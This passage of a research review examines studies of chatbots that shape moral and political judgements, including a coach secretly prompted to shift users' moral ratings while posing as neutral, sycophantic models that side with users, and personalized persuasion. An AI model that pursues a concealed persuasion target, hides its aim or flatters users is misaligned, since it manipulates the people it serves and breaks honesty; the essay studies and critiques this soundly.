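So people can discover that they don't understand something and keep their opinion of it, which isn't necessarily stubborn. Marta might be unable to explain why independence matters so much to a man of 84 and still be right that it does. Someone's confidence can also drop for reasons unrelated to the belief under discussion. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that trying to explain one thing can expose the illusion of understanding unrelated things too. If that is right, a person may feel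 less sure after a Socratic conversation only because being asked to explain herself was humbling, without having found a weakness in her view.

### Whether doubt and moderation are improvements

Becoming less confident is an improvement only for people who were too confident. If someone is 90 percent sure of each of ten claims and nine are true, her confidence is about right, and a conversation that lowers it to 80 percent makes her judgement worse. If only six are true, she should be much less sure. There are good reasons to doubt most of the theories that Meyer and colleagues used, so lower ratings were probably more accurate on average. But that improvement came from the researchers choosing the theories well. The trial didn't include people who rejected the theories, and Chip's questions might have made those people less sure of their view too.

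Doubt can also favor one decision over another. If the nurse becomes less certain that she should report her colleague, she will most likely say nothing, because reporting takes effort. If Marta becomes less certain about moving her father, he stays where he is until somebody decides otherwise. An assistant that questioned every option equally hard could therefore still make people less likely to act.

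In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a chatbot with the explicit aim of making people more willing to recognize that their beliefs might be wrong. The study had 400 participants. A language model taught one group about the limits of their knowledge, openness to opposing views, and revising beliefs in light of evidence. It then asked them Socratic questions as they applied these ideas to various situations and made up their own examples. The control group had an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

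On a seven-point scale, humility rose by 0.26 points after the Socratic lesson and 0.07 after the other conversation. The 0.19-point difference is a moderate effect by the usual standards (0.46 on a measure almost identical to Cohen's *d*), and it was the same two weeks later. Most people changed little, if at all. About 14 percent of the Socratic group improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with about 4 percent of the control group.

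Humility does seem like a good thing to aim for, and past studies have linked it to more accurate judgement. But the participants rated their own humility after a lesson on what humility is, so some may have learned to give humbler answers without thinking any differently. The persistence over two weeks counts against a brief wish to please the researchers, although people could have remembered the lesson. Mahjabin and Baten combined teaching with questioning, so their experiment can't show what the questions did on their own. It also doesn't test whether people became less sure of the particular beliefs they had wrong.

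#### The politics of the middle

Braley and colleagues made movement from an extreme position toward middle ground one of their main outcomes and named it "compromise", which suggests that they considered it desirable. Such movement can shift public opinion in one direction, even though it seems neutral because everyone gives up something. Where the middle lies also depends on how someone draws the slider.

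Suppose that 80 out of 100 people put themselves at −4 on the question about guns and 20 put themselves at +4. The average is −2.4. If a Socratic dialogue moves every person one point toward the middle, the average becomes −1.8. Opinion as a whole has moved toward the minority, even though the model treated everyone alike and nobody changed sides. Something like this may have happened in the Stanford experiment. Pei and colleagues plot the results on a line running from majority to minority views and report that the dialogue helped people consider minority viewpoints. This may be healthy in a democracy, where majorities often ignore minorities, but if the minority were wrong about the facts, opinion would have moved in the wrong direction.

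More moderate opinions don't guarantee that people become better citizens in other ways, either. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, support for democratic norms fell among people who defended their own view against a chatbot, compared with those who defended it in an essay (*d* = 0.35). The finding is tentative because there were so few essays, but researchers who measured only moderation would have counted these conversations as a success.

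We can judge such shifts by comparing them with what happens when people talk to each other. In a deliberative poll, a cross-section of the public learns about an issue and discusses it in small groups. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that people who discussed a policy with an AI tended to shift in the same direction as people in deliberative polls on that policy, while the control group showed no such pattern. This is reassuring because the human groups had no language model to lead them. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether moderation itself is good, since opinions often converge in deliberative polls too, and people in a group have their own reasons to be agreeable.

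The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in July 2025 that Washington, D.C. would be the first American city to use deliberation.io, whose tools include Socratic dialogue. Enríquez's *Research* page describes a planned experiment with 150,000 people in Ghana on reforming the country's constitution. If a Socratic model made all the participants slightly more moderate, supporters of the existing constitution might gain more than those who want to replace it.

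## An ethics coach secretly told to shift moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to act as a friendly, neutral-sounding ethics coach, to move each person's moral judgement in an assigned direction, and to keep that direction secret. The Stanford chatbot that asked people about guns and abortion had no assigned target, and Chip's instructions only leaned toward doubt.

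### Eight mild wrongs

Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, most of them in their early twenties, rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. They also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In others, a judge takes a case in which his friend is the defendant, a man loudly tells his wife that her cooking tastes awful, and a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. People in a pilot study had rated these events near the middle of the immorality scale, which left room for ratings to rise or fall.

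After rating an event, each participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. The conversation was about the event in four cases and, as a control, about everyday topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs in the other four. Both chatbots ran on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Participants spoke aloud in Chinese and the chatbot replied in writing. The experimenter didn't understand Chinese, so participants could talk without worrying about being judged. Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 participants rated the events once more.

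The prompt for the conversations about the events described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and included the participant's first rating. The coach had to lower a rating above 5 and raise one below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was supposed to use questions and comparisons, without judging the participant or revealing its aim. It would restate the event, ask for the participant's reasons, bring up considerations that favored its direction, and end each turn with another question.

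Lara and Deckers want the user of a Socratic assistant to propose the first solution and make the final decision. This coach met both conditions, because the participant rated the event before the conversation and again, independently, after it.

### One manager, two sets of questions

The questions in this table are illustrative, not quotations from the experiment. They use the kinds of considerations that the coach's instructions listed for each direction.

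| To make the promotion seem worse | To make it seem less bad |
|---|---|
| Who else was hoping for the job, and what will they now think about working hard? | What pressure might the manager's family have put on him? |
| What does a manager owe to people who can't choose their boss? | Could he know something about her work that you don't? |
| What might happen to the team if she is bad at the new job? | If she does badly, how easily could the company reverse the promotion? |
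| Could he have let somebody else decide? | How does this compare with a manager who takes bribes? |

All eight questions are open, and none includes a judgement about whether the promotion was wrong. Someone who wanted to judge the manager fairly would probably consider all of them. But a participant who rated the promotion an 8 would be asked only questions like those on the right, and one who rated it a 3 would be asked only questions like those on the left. Either list could be half of a fair conversation, so a participant would find it hard to notice that anything was missing.

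The question about bribes also shows how much a comparison can affect a moral judgement. Promoting a relative looks mild next to bribery, but it would look much worse next to a manager's practice of removing the names from every application before reading it. Both comparisons are accurate. This is one reason to agree with Philipp Koralus that phrasing something as a question guarantees nothing.

The coach's instructions also told it to offer comparisons, widely accepted principles and "supplementary considerations", which it could phrase as statements rather than questions. Teng and colleagues recorded the conversations but include none of them in the paper, so it's unclear how much of them consisted of questions, or whether the questions were what changed people's ratings.

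### What changed

Only 26 of the people who completed the follow-up had given a rating below 5 to any event they discussed with the coach, so the coach pushed only those 26 in both directions. The table shows their average ratings.

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach pushed for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Coach pushed for a more lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
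| Chat about an everyday topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people, ratings in the lenient direction fell slightly further, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

In Ming Pao's *AI Era*, co-author Benjamin Becker says that most participants considered the manager's decision 80 percent unethical, but that it seemed less bad after five minutes with the AI. Judgements did soften in the lenient conversations, but only by about half a point on average on a nine-point scale, and participants still thought the events they had condemned were clearly wrong.

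Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but this seems to be a mistake. Ratings didn't change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. The claim depends on reported values of Cohen's *d* that rise from 1.58 to 2.27 in the stricter direction and from 0.74 to 1.04 in the lenient one. These values appear to be the standard deviations of people's changes, and *d* is the mean change divided by that standard deviation. The paper's significance tests fit this reading and not the printed one. Dividing gives a still sizable *d* of 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 at the follow-up in the stricter direction, and 0.54 and 0.51 in the lenient one.

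Punishment ratings moved inconsistently. When the coach pushed for stricter judgements, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25 at the follow-up, but only the overall rise was statistically significant. When it pushed for leniency, they hardly changed. Teng and colleagues point out that the prompt targeted immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat the two judgements as distinct. But someone who had really come to think that the teacher with the ruler did nothing very bad would probably also want a milder punishment for him. Some people may therefore have changed their immorality ratings without changing their moral views very much.

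### Both directions lead to the middle

The coach's task was to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Regression to the mean does the same thing without a coach.

Moral ratings fluctuate enough for this to matter. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports on 288 people who judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judged them again about a week later. Nobody tried to persuade them in the meantime, yet about half of the ratings changed, by an average of almost two points on a seven-point scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

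With a correlation of that size, unusually high or low ratings should move about a third of the way back to the average on their own. The average first rating in Hong Kong was about 6, so ratings should fall by half a point from 7.5 and rise by almost one point from 3.2. The actual changes after two weeks were a fall of 0.5 and a rise of 1.5, so regression alone might explain the whole lenient shift and more than half of the stricter one. This is a rough estimate, because ratings of rude husbands may be steadier than ratings of life-and-death dilemmas. It also doesn't apply to the ratings given straight after the conversation, when people could easily remember their first answer.

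Regression to the mean can look like influence. Yu and Chen asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces and told them that other students' average ratings were on the screen but invisible. A computer had made up these averages by adding to or subtracting from each student's own ratings. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward the averages they had never seen. The computer had tended to set low averages for faces that a student rated highly, and the effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings. The Hong Kong coach's target depended even more strictly on the first rating.

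A control group is the usual remedy for regression toward the mean, and *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* notes a general consensus that it is the best one. But the control average in the table above combines high and low ratings. If the high ratings drift down and the low ratings drift up, the average can stay near 5.4, so a stable average doesn't rule out regression.

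Teng and colleagues' overall measure of persuasion has the same problem. For the coach, they counted any change in the intended direction as positive, whether up or down, and divided it by the first rating. For the control conversations, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose one event's rating falls from 8 to 7 and another's rises from 4 to 5. If the coach was told to push the ratings in those directions, the changes count as 1/8 and 1/4, an average of 0.19, but in the control condition they count as −1/8 and 1/4, an average of 0.06. The coach would seem three times as persuasive even if it had no effect. The published scores straight after the conversation were 0.09 for the coach and −0.02 for the control, and part of that gap could come from the scoring.

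#### The reply in the supplement

Teng and colleagues respond to the worry about regression in their supplement. They split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it, and compared each set with the coached ratings that started on the same side, which is much fairer. Straight after the conversation, the coached ratings had moved significantly in both directions and the control ratings had not. The groups were small, with about 49 people in the lenient comparison and 23 in the stricter one, and the difference in the lenient direction only just reached statistical significance.

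By the follow-up, the comparisons were down to about 43 and 19 people. Control ratings that started high had fallen significantly too, although those participants had only chatted about everyday topics. The coached ratings had not changed significantly since the conversation, which Teng and colleagues take as proof that the coach's influence lasted. But if the control ratings fell while the coached ones stayed where they were, the gap between them shrank. Low control ratings also drifted upward, though not enough to show a clear difference from the coached ones. Showing a lasting effect would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the follow-up between coached and control ratings that started on the same side. The paper doesn't report that test.

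The study does contain a cleaner test. When someone's first rating was exactly 5, the coach chose at random whether to push it up or down. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so any difference between them would be due to the coach. Teng and colleagues don't report these ratings separately, perhaps because there were too few.

### No coach without a hidden aim

People who talked about cats did not spend five minutes thinking about the manager. So even the immediate effect could come from thinking about the event or answering questions about it, rather than from the coach's hidden direction. In the Stanford experiment on guns, people with extreme positions became more moderate after Socratic questions that had no assigned target. An honest Socratic coach might also have moved the ratings in Hong Kong toward the middle.

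In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues used better comparisons. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far. Some participants then recorded their views alone, while the rest had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. The researchers either told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, or assigned it no stance. They never told it to persuade.

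Compared with speaking alone, talking to the model told to argue that feminism had not gone far enough moved people about 1 point toward that view. Talking to the model given the opposite stance moved them about 0.4 points the other way. But the model with no assigned stance also moved people almost 0.4 points toward "not far enough". Compared with that model, the instructions made a difference of roughly 0.6 points in one direction and 0.75 in the other. Some of the gap between the 1-point and 0.4-point shifts therefore came from how the model talked about feminism by default, rather than from being better at arguing for feminism than against it.

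In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants prepared for an online discussion by talking with a chatbot that always opposed their views, always supported them, or presented both sides. People who talked with the opposing chatbot were more likely to change their opinion than people in the other two groups. Every group discussed the issue with a chatbot, so thinking or talking about it can't alone explain the difference.

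### Whether anyone noticed

Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the coach and the everyday chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because the researchers never asked whether the coach seemed to be pushing in some direction, and a participant could notice the push and still like the coach. It's also unclear what people meant by calling a chatbot convincing after a chat about cats and dogs.

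Some participants may have guessed the study's purpose, since four times they rated an event, discussed it and immediately rated it again. After hearing about the manager's difficult family for five minutes, a person may feel that repeating her rating would look stubborn. She might lower it by a point out of politeness, which would be counted as persuasion.

Still, ratings like these would be a poor safeguard if the coach did influence people. Frantzi and colleagues found that participants considered the model about equally persuasive whichever stance it had, although it changed their opinions by different amounts. They found it more persuasive when it flattered and accommodated them, but this had no detectable connection with how far their opinions moved. So the coach and the everyday chatbot could get equal ratings because the coach had no influence, or because people underestimate how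 much a chatbot influences them.

Asking people directly would be better. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice, on subjects such as loneliness and investing, from a chatbot randomly assigned either a hidden incentive or none. Afterward, participants described the experience in their own words, so the researchers could compare these accounts with the measured changes in belief. The researchers also tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

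Checking for leading questions might not expose a hidden aim either. Frantzi and colleagues checked each conversation for questions that take a disputed premise for granted. These were more common when GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far. When arguing this, it also offered less evidence and often avoided people's objections. But a coach can ask who else was hoping for the promotion without assuming anything false or disputed, so such questions would pass this check.

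### A stronger test of lasting moral change

The Hong Kong study gives reasonable evidence that five minutes with the coach changed ratings for at least a few minutes. It doesn't show that the hidden direction caused the change, or that the change lasted. The prompt does show that an operator can give an ordinary commercial model a secret target while also asking it to be neutral and use open questions, so a coach that does both may still have one. This coach's targets lay toward the middle, but an operator could just as easily choose a single target for everybody, such as greater tolerance of managers who promote their relatives.

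*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that chatbots can have a lasting effect on moral judgements. The researchers set up two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as not harming people, and the other from whatever produces the best overall outcome. In a preregistered experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, then discussed them a week later with one of the two versions, assigned at random. Regression to the mean should therefore have affected both groups equally.

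People's judgements shifted toward the outlook of the version they had talked to. Two weeks later, when they judged the dilemmas alone again, the groups still differed in how much weight they gave to rules (*d* = 0.53) and to outcomes (*d* = 0.73). The influence of the rule-based version had partly faded.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group who judged the dilemmas alone. Both versions again shifted people's judgements compared with this group. Participants then considered 11 policies that their local government might introduce, which they had not discussed with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the greater concern for rules made people less willing to vote for each of them, including abortion freedom, compulsory vaccination and a ban on private gun ownership. They suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as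 they are. The effect on votes is less certain than the shift in judgements, because the estimate relies partly on correlations between people's moral outlook and their votes. The outcome-based version had no comparable effect on votes.

These chatbots explained and defended a moral principle, so the experiments don't show whether questions alone could shift people's judgements. A direct test would take people who gave the manager the same first rating and randomly assign them to a coach that asks only questions favouring a stricter judgement, only questions favouring a more lenient one, or a balanced mixture. Researchers would ask them again weeks later what they think of the manager and why.

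## What people do with moral advice from ordinary chatbots

Few people will talk to a chatbot secretly instructed to act as an ethics coach. But anyone with a moral problem can ask an ordinary chatbot what to do, and it will often just recommend a course of action.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, starting a new conversation each time, and got some answers for the sacrifice and some against. They then tested whether these contradictory answers would influence people (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

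Each participant read one answer and judged one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can hit a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

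In both versions, people's judgements shifted toward the advice they had read. In the bridge version, 63 percent thought pushing was right if ChatGPT had recommended it, and 25 percent if it had advised against it. With a "moral advisor", the figures were 72 and 17 percent, according to the follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025).

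The effect on a typical reader may be smaller. The researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. People who barely noticed the advice were probably less influenced by it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how much either answer changed what people would otherwise have thought.

Asked afterward, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure could be about right, even if it sounds like a delusion. In the bridge version, the judgements of people given opposite advice by ChatGPT differed by 38 percentage points. Suppose 38 out of every 100 people would have followed ChatGPT whichever answer it gave. About half of them would have received advice that matched what they already thought, so the advice would have changed the judgement of only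 about 19.

Participants often failed to recognise that the advice had changed their own judgement. The researchers used participants' answers to work out what each would, by their own account, have thought without advice. On average, these hypothetical judgements should have been the same whichever advice people had read, but among people advised by ChatGPT, they differed about as much as the real ones. Many participants had apparently mistaken ChatGPT's view for their own. They thought others were more easily influenced, and only 67 percent believed that the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

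Later studies mostly support the finding that AI advice influences people about as much as human advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports this result from two studies with 1,925 people, although the advice did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but this was unrelated to their trust in AI. In a four-study dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors.

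ChatGPT has stopped giving contradictory answers. By the time of their second paper, Krügel and colleagues found that it reliably recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models consistently favored inaction and tended to answer "no". These leanings are hard to reconcile, but any consistent leaning would matter more for public opinion than the old inconsistency, because it pushes everyone the same way, while the effects of random advice roughly cancel out.

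### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT gave arguments for its recommendations. In the 2025 paper, Krügel and colleagues tested whether those arguments were what persuaded people. They took one answer in favor of the sacrifice and one against it, and made a second version of each by deleting everything except the recommendation. All 1,269 participants in the analysis judged the bridge dilemma.

| Advice came from | Reasons included | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
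|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Giving reasons for the advice made no detectable difference, whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. Each comparison involved about 300 people, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of a few points from giving reasons. But the advice moved people by more than 40 points in every row, so reasons can't account for much of its effect.

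People found the advice more plausible when it included reasons, but they weren't more likely to follow it. Those who followed advice from ChatGPT also rated it more plausible than those who followed identical advice from the moral advisor did, even though they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow the advice first and look for a justification afterward, and that if the advisor has little authority, they tell themselves the advice was convincing.

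*Justification optional* (2026) suggests that people follow moral advice because a dilemma is unpleasant, since both options are bad, and advice offers an easy way out. This would explain why neither the reasons nor the advisor mattered much. It is still a conjecture, since nobody measured whether the advice relieved any distress, and the published version of the paper says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

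Another, more hopeful explanation is that people already knew the argument that was deleted from ChatGPT's answer. The main argument for pushing the stranger is that five lives are more than one, which anyone can see from the dilemma itself. The experiment shows that familiar reasons add little, but a reason that someone had never considered might do more. In the conspiracy experiments, where the AI often had facts that people didn't know, taking away its evidence and reasoning removed most of the effect.

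The result is a problem for advisors that explain their recommendations. Even if designers hope the explanation will stop users from just deferring, some users might follow the recommendation anyway and believe that the explanation had convinced them. A careful user could still use the explanation to find mistakes.

This is more encouraging for the Socratic assistant, because the recommendation seems to be what moves people, and the assistant doesn't give one. However, someone who badly wants a way out of a dilemma may look for one in the questions. If the assistant asks Marta whether she has thought about what another fall would do to her father, she could easily take that as advice to choose the care home.

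### Deferring, but not to nonsense

Ethan Landes had argued for "inspiration machines" that get people to see moral reasons for themselves, and he later tested how people respond to a chatbot's reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies with British participants. The studies used everyday dilemmas because people rarely face choices like whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

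In the first study, 189 people read advice recommending either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale, selfish advice made people's answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice was no more persuasive when they thought he wrote it.

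In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI for help with other problems, and half of them got useless answers. The AI told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plants. It then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on one of the dilemmas. People who had seen the useless answers trusted the AI much less, but its advice changed their judgements just as much.

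In the third study, the AI advised 663 people to take the selfish option. Some saw good reasons for it, and some saw only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. Others saw absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons didn't increase this effect by a statistically significant amount. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous.

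Landes and colleagues conclude that people checked whether each piece of advice seemed good enough and, if it did, deferred to it. They conclude that neither the quality of the reasons nor the reputation of the source influenced people.

I would be cautious about the claim that good reasons add nothing. 

The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of *d* = 0.25 in people's final answers, which is eight or nine points on this scale. The study could therefore have missed a real advantage of three points.

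An equal effect also doesn't prove that people deferred. The bare recommendation came with a summary that mentioned both prices, so people could easily work out for themselves the reason for selling online. On Howell's account, someone isn't deferring if advice prompts her to see a reason for herself. Most participants said that the AI hadn't affected their answer, but this fits either explanation, since people are bad at noticing when advice has influenced them.

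Both research groups' main finding is that reasons added little and that it hardly mattered whether the advisor was human. They differ over how indiscriminately people follow advice. Krügel and colleagues write that we follow "any advice we get", but people didn't follow the advice about sentient laptops. The idea that people want an easy way out also fits the laptop dilemma less well, because choosing between an uncle and $100 isn't very painful. Perhaps people follow advice for relief when a choice is painful and to avoid thinking hard when it is minor, but neither group has tested this.

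### How people rate AI's moral commentary

People rate AI's moral commentary highly when they don't know where it came from. The psychologist Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of answers explaining why an action, such as wearing a ripped T-shirt to one's mother's funeral, was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one answer and a college-educated adult had written the other. Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* that participants generally found GPT-4's answers more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified it about 80 percent of the time, often by its wording and length.

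College-educated adults answering a survey are an easy comparison for a language model. But newer work by Dillion and colleagues, which Landes and colleagues cite, found that people also rated a model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Myers and Everett found that people trust a moral advisor less when they are told it is an AI rather than a human, even if the advice is identical.

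These ratings predict influence poorly, as the case of the philosopher and the AI with the potted plants showed. A survey showing that people distrust AI on moral questions is therefore weak evidence that they will ignore its advice.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can also fail by telling people what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

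Reddit users aren't the final authority on right and wrong, and a friend might have been kinder. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. A cleaner test gives a model both sides of the same conflict, each told by the person involved. If the model sides with both, its verdicts contradict each other, so no human baseline is needed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy.

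Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the approving and disapproving AIs' effects, in points on a seven-point scale.

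| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behavior. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of people who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. Neither a warmer tone nor believing that a human had written the reply affected these judgements.

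People also preferred the AI that agreed with them. After discussing their own conflicts, they rated its integrity about 9 percent higher and its competence about 8 percent higher, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. People described the agreeing and disapproving AIs as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Those who saw their advisor as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

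One possible reason is that the approving AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the Stanford experiments, by contrast, Socratic questions seemed to moderate people's views by making them consider other perspectives.

The third experiment is weaker evidence about bad advice than it seems. According to the 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, regardless of what had happened. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and if the disapproving version talked them into apologizing, this would be counted as a benefit.

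#### Neutral replies

The experiments also had no neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. So the table can't show how much of each difference came from approval and how much from disapproval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Perhaps disapproval caused much of the effect in the earlier experiments, or perhaps the neutral AI also came across as approving. The studies measured different things, so it's hard to tell why their results differ.

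The same researchers found small effects over a longer period. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They felt better understood by the AI but did not become humbler about their own opinions.

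### The first and the last word

Lara and Deckers' rule that users have the first and last word protects them from an advisor that imposes its own views, but not from one that reflects their views back to them.

The assistant starts with the user's version of events because the user speaks first. Marta might say that her brother is tired of driving and so wants their father in a care home, while her brother might say that Marta refuses to discuss their father's falls. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) points out that language models judge dilemmas as presented and can't find out what the user has left out. A Socratic assistant could at least ask Marta how her brother would describe the situation, but it would still get only her account of his view.

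A sycophantic assistant could side with Marta without telling her she was right, by asking how she has stayed so patient or what her father would lose if her brother got his way. Stanford University (2026) notes that the models Cheng tested seldom called users "right" and usually used neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

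Even an honest assistant might seem to approve of a user's opinion. In an example from the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, a user states an opinion and asks what to do next. If the model makes suggestions without questioning the opinion, she may take that as agreement. Likewise, once the assistant starts looking for available care homes, Marta may conclude that she has passed the test.

If the assistant reliably checked for contradictions and uncommon values, it would be much less sycophantic than the models in these experiments. But its designers would have to build it on a language model that may tend to side with users, and its rules don't specify how strongly it should challenge them.

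Sycophancy also steers people, although nobody has to choose the direction. Unlike the covert ethics coach, which pushed people away from their first judgement, a sycophantic assistant reinforces it. Marta and her brother could each consult the same assistant and become more certain of their opposing views.

Users also decide whether to come back. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Some users would put up with uncomfortable questions, as Lara hoped, but a company that depends on returning users would have a reason to make the questions easier.

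## Political conversations with and without an assigned side

Political opinions combine beliefs about facts with judgements about values, as Marta's decision about her father does. Researchers have run far larger experiments on political opinions than on everyday moral problems. In most of these experiments, the language model was instructed to persuade people, for example to support a particular tax policy. In others it was given no side, which is closer to how people use an ordinary chatbot and to what philosophers want from a Socratic assistant.

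### Debates against GPT-4

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate online, some against another person and some against GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received personal information about the participant and could use it to tailor arguments.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had this information. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were then 82 percent higher than in debates between two humans. If half of the people who debated a human came to agree more with their opponent, an 82 percent increase in the odds would raise that share to about 65 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 26 to 161 percent. Without the personal information, the odds were 21 percent higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Human debaters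 were no more persuasive with the information, and if anything were less so.

This would be a concern for a moral advisor such as iSAGE, which would have access to ten years of Marta's messages, though later evidence on personalization is less worrying.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

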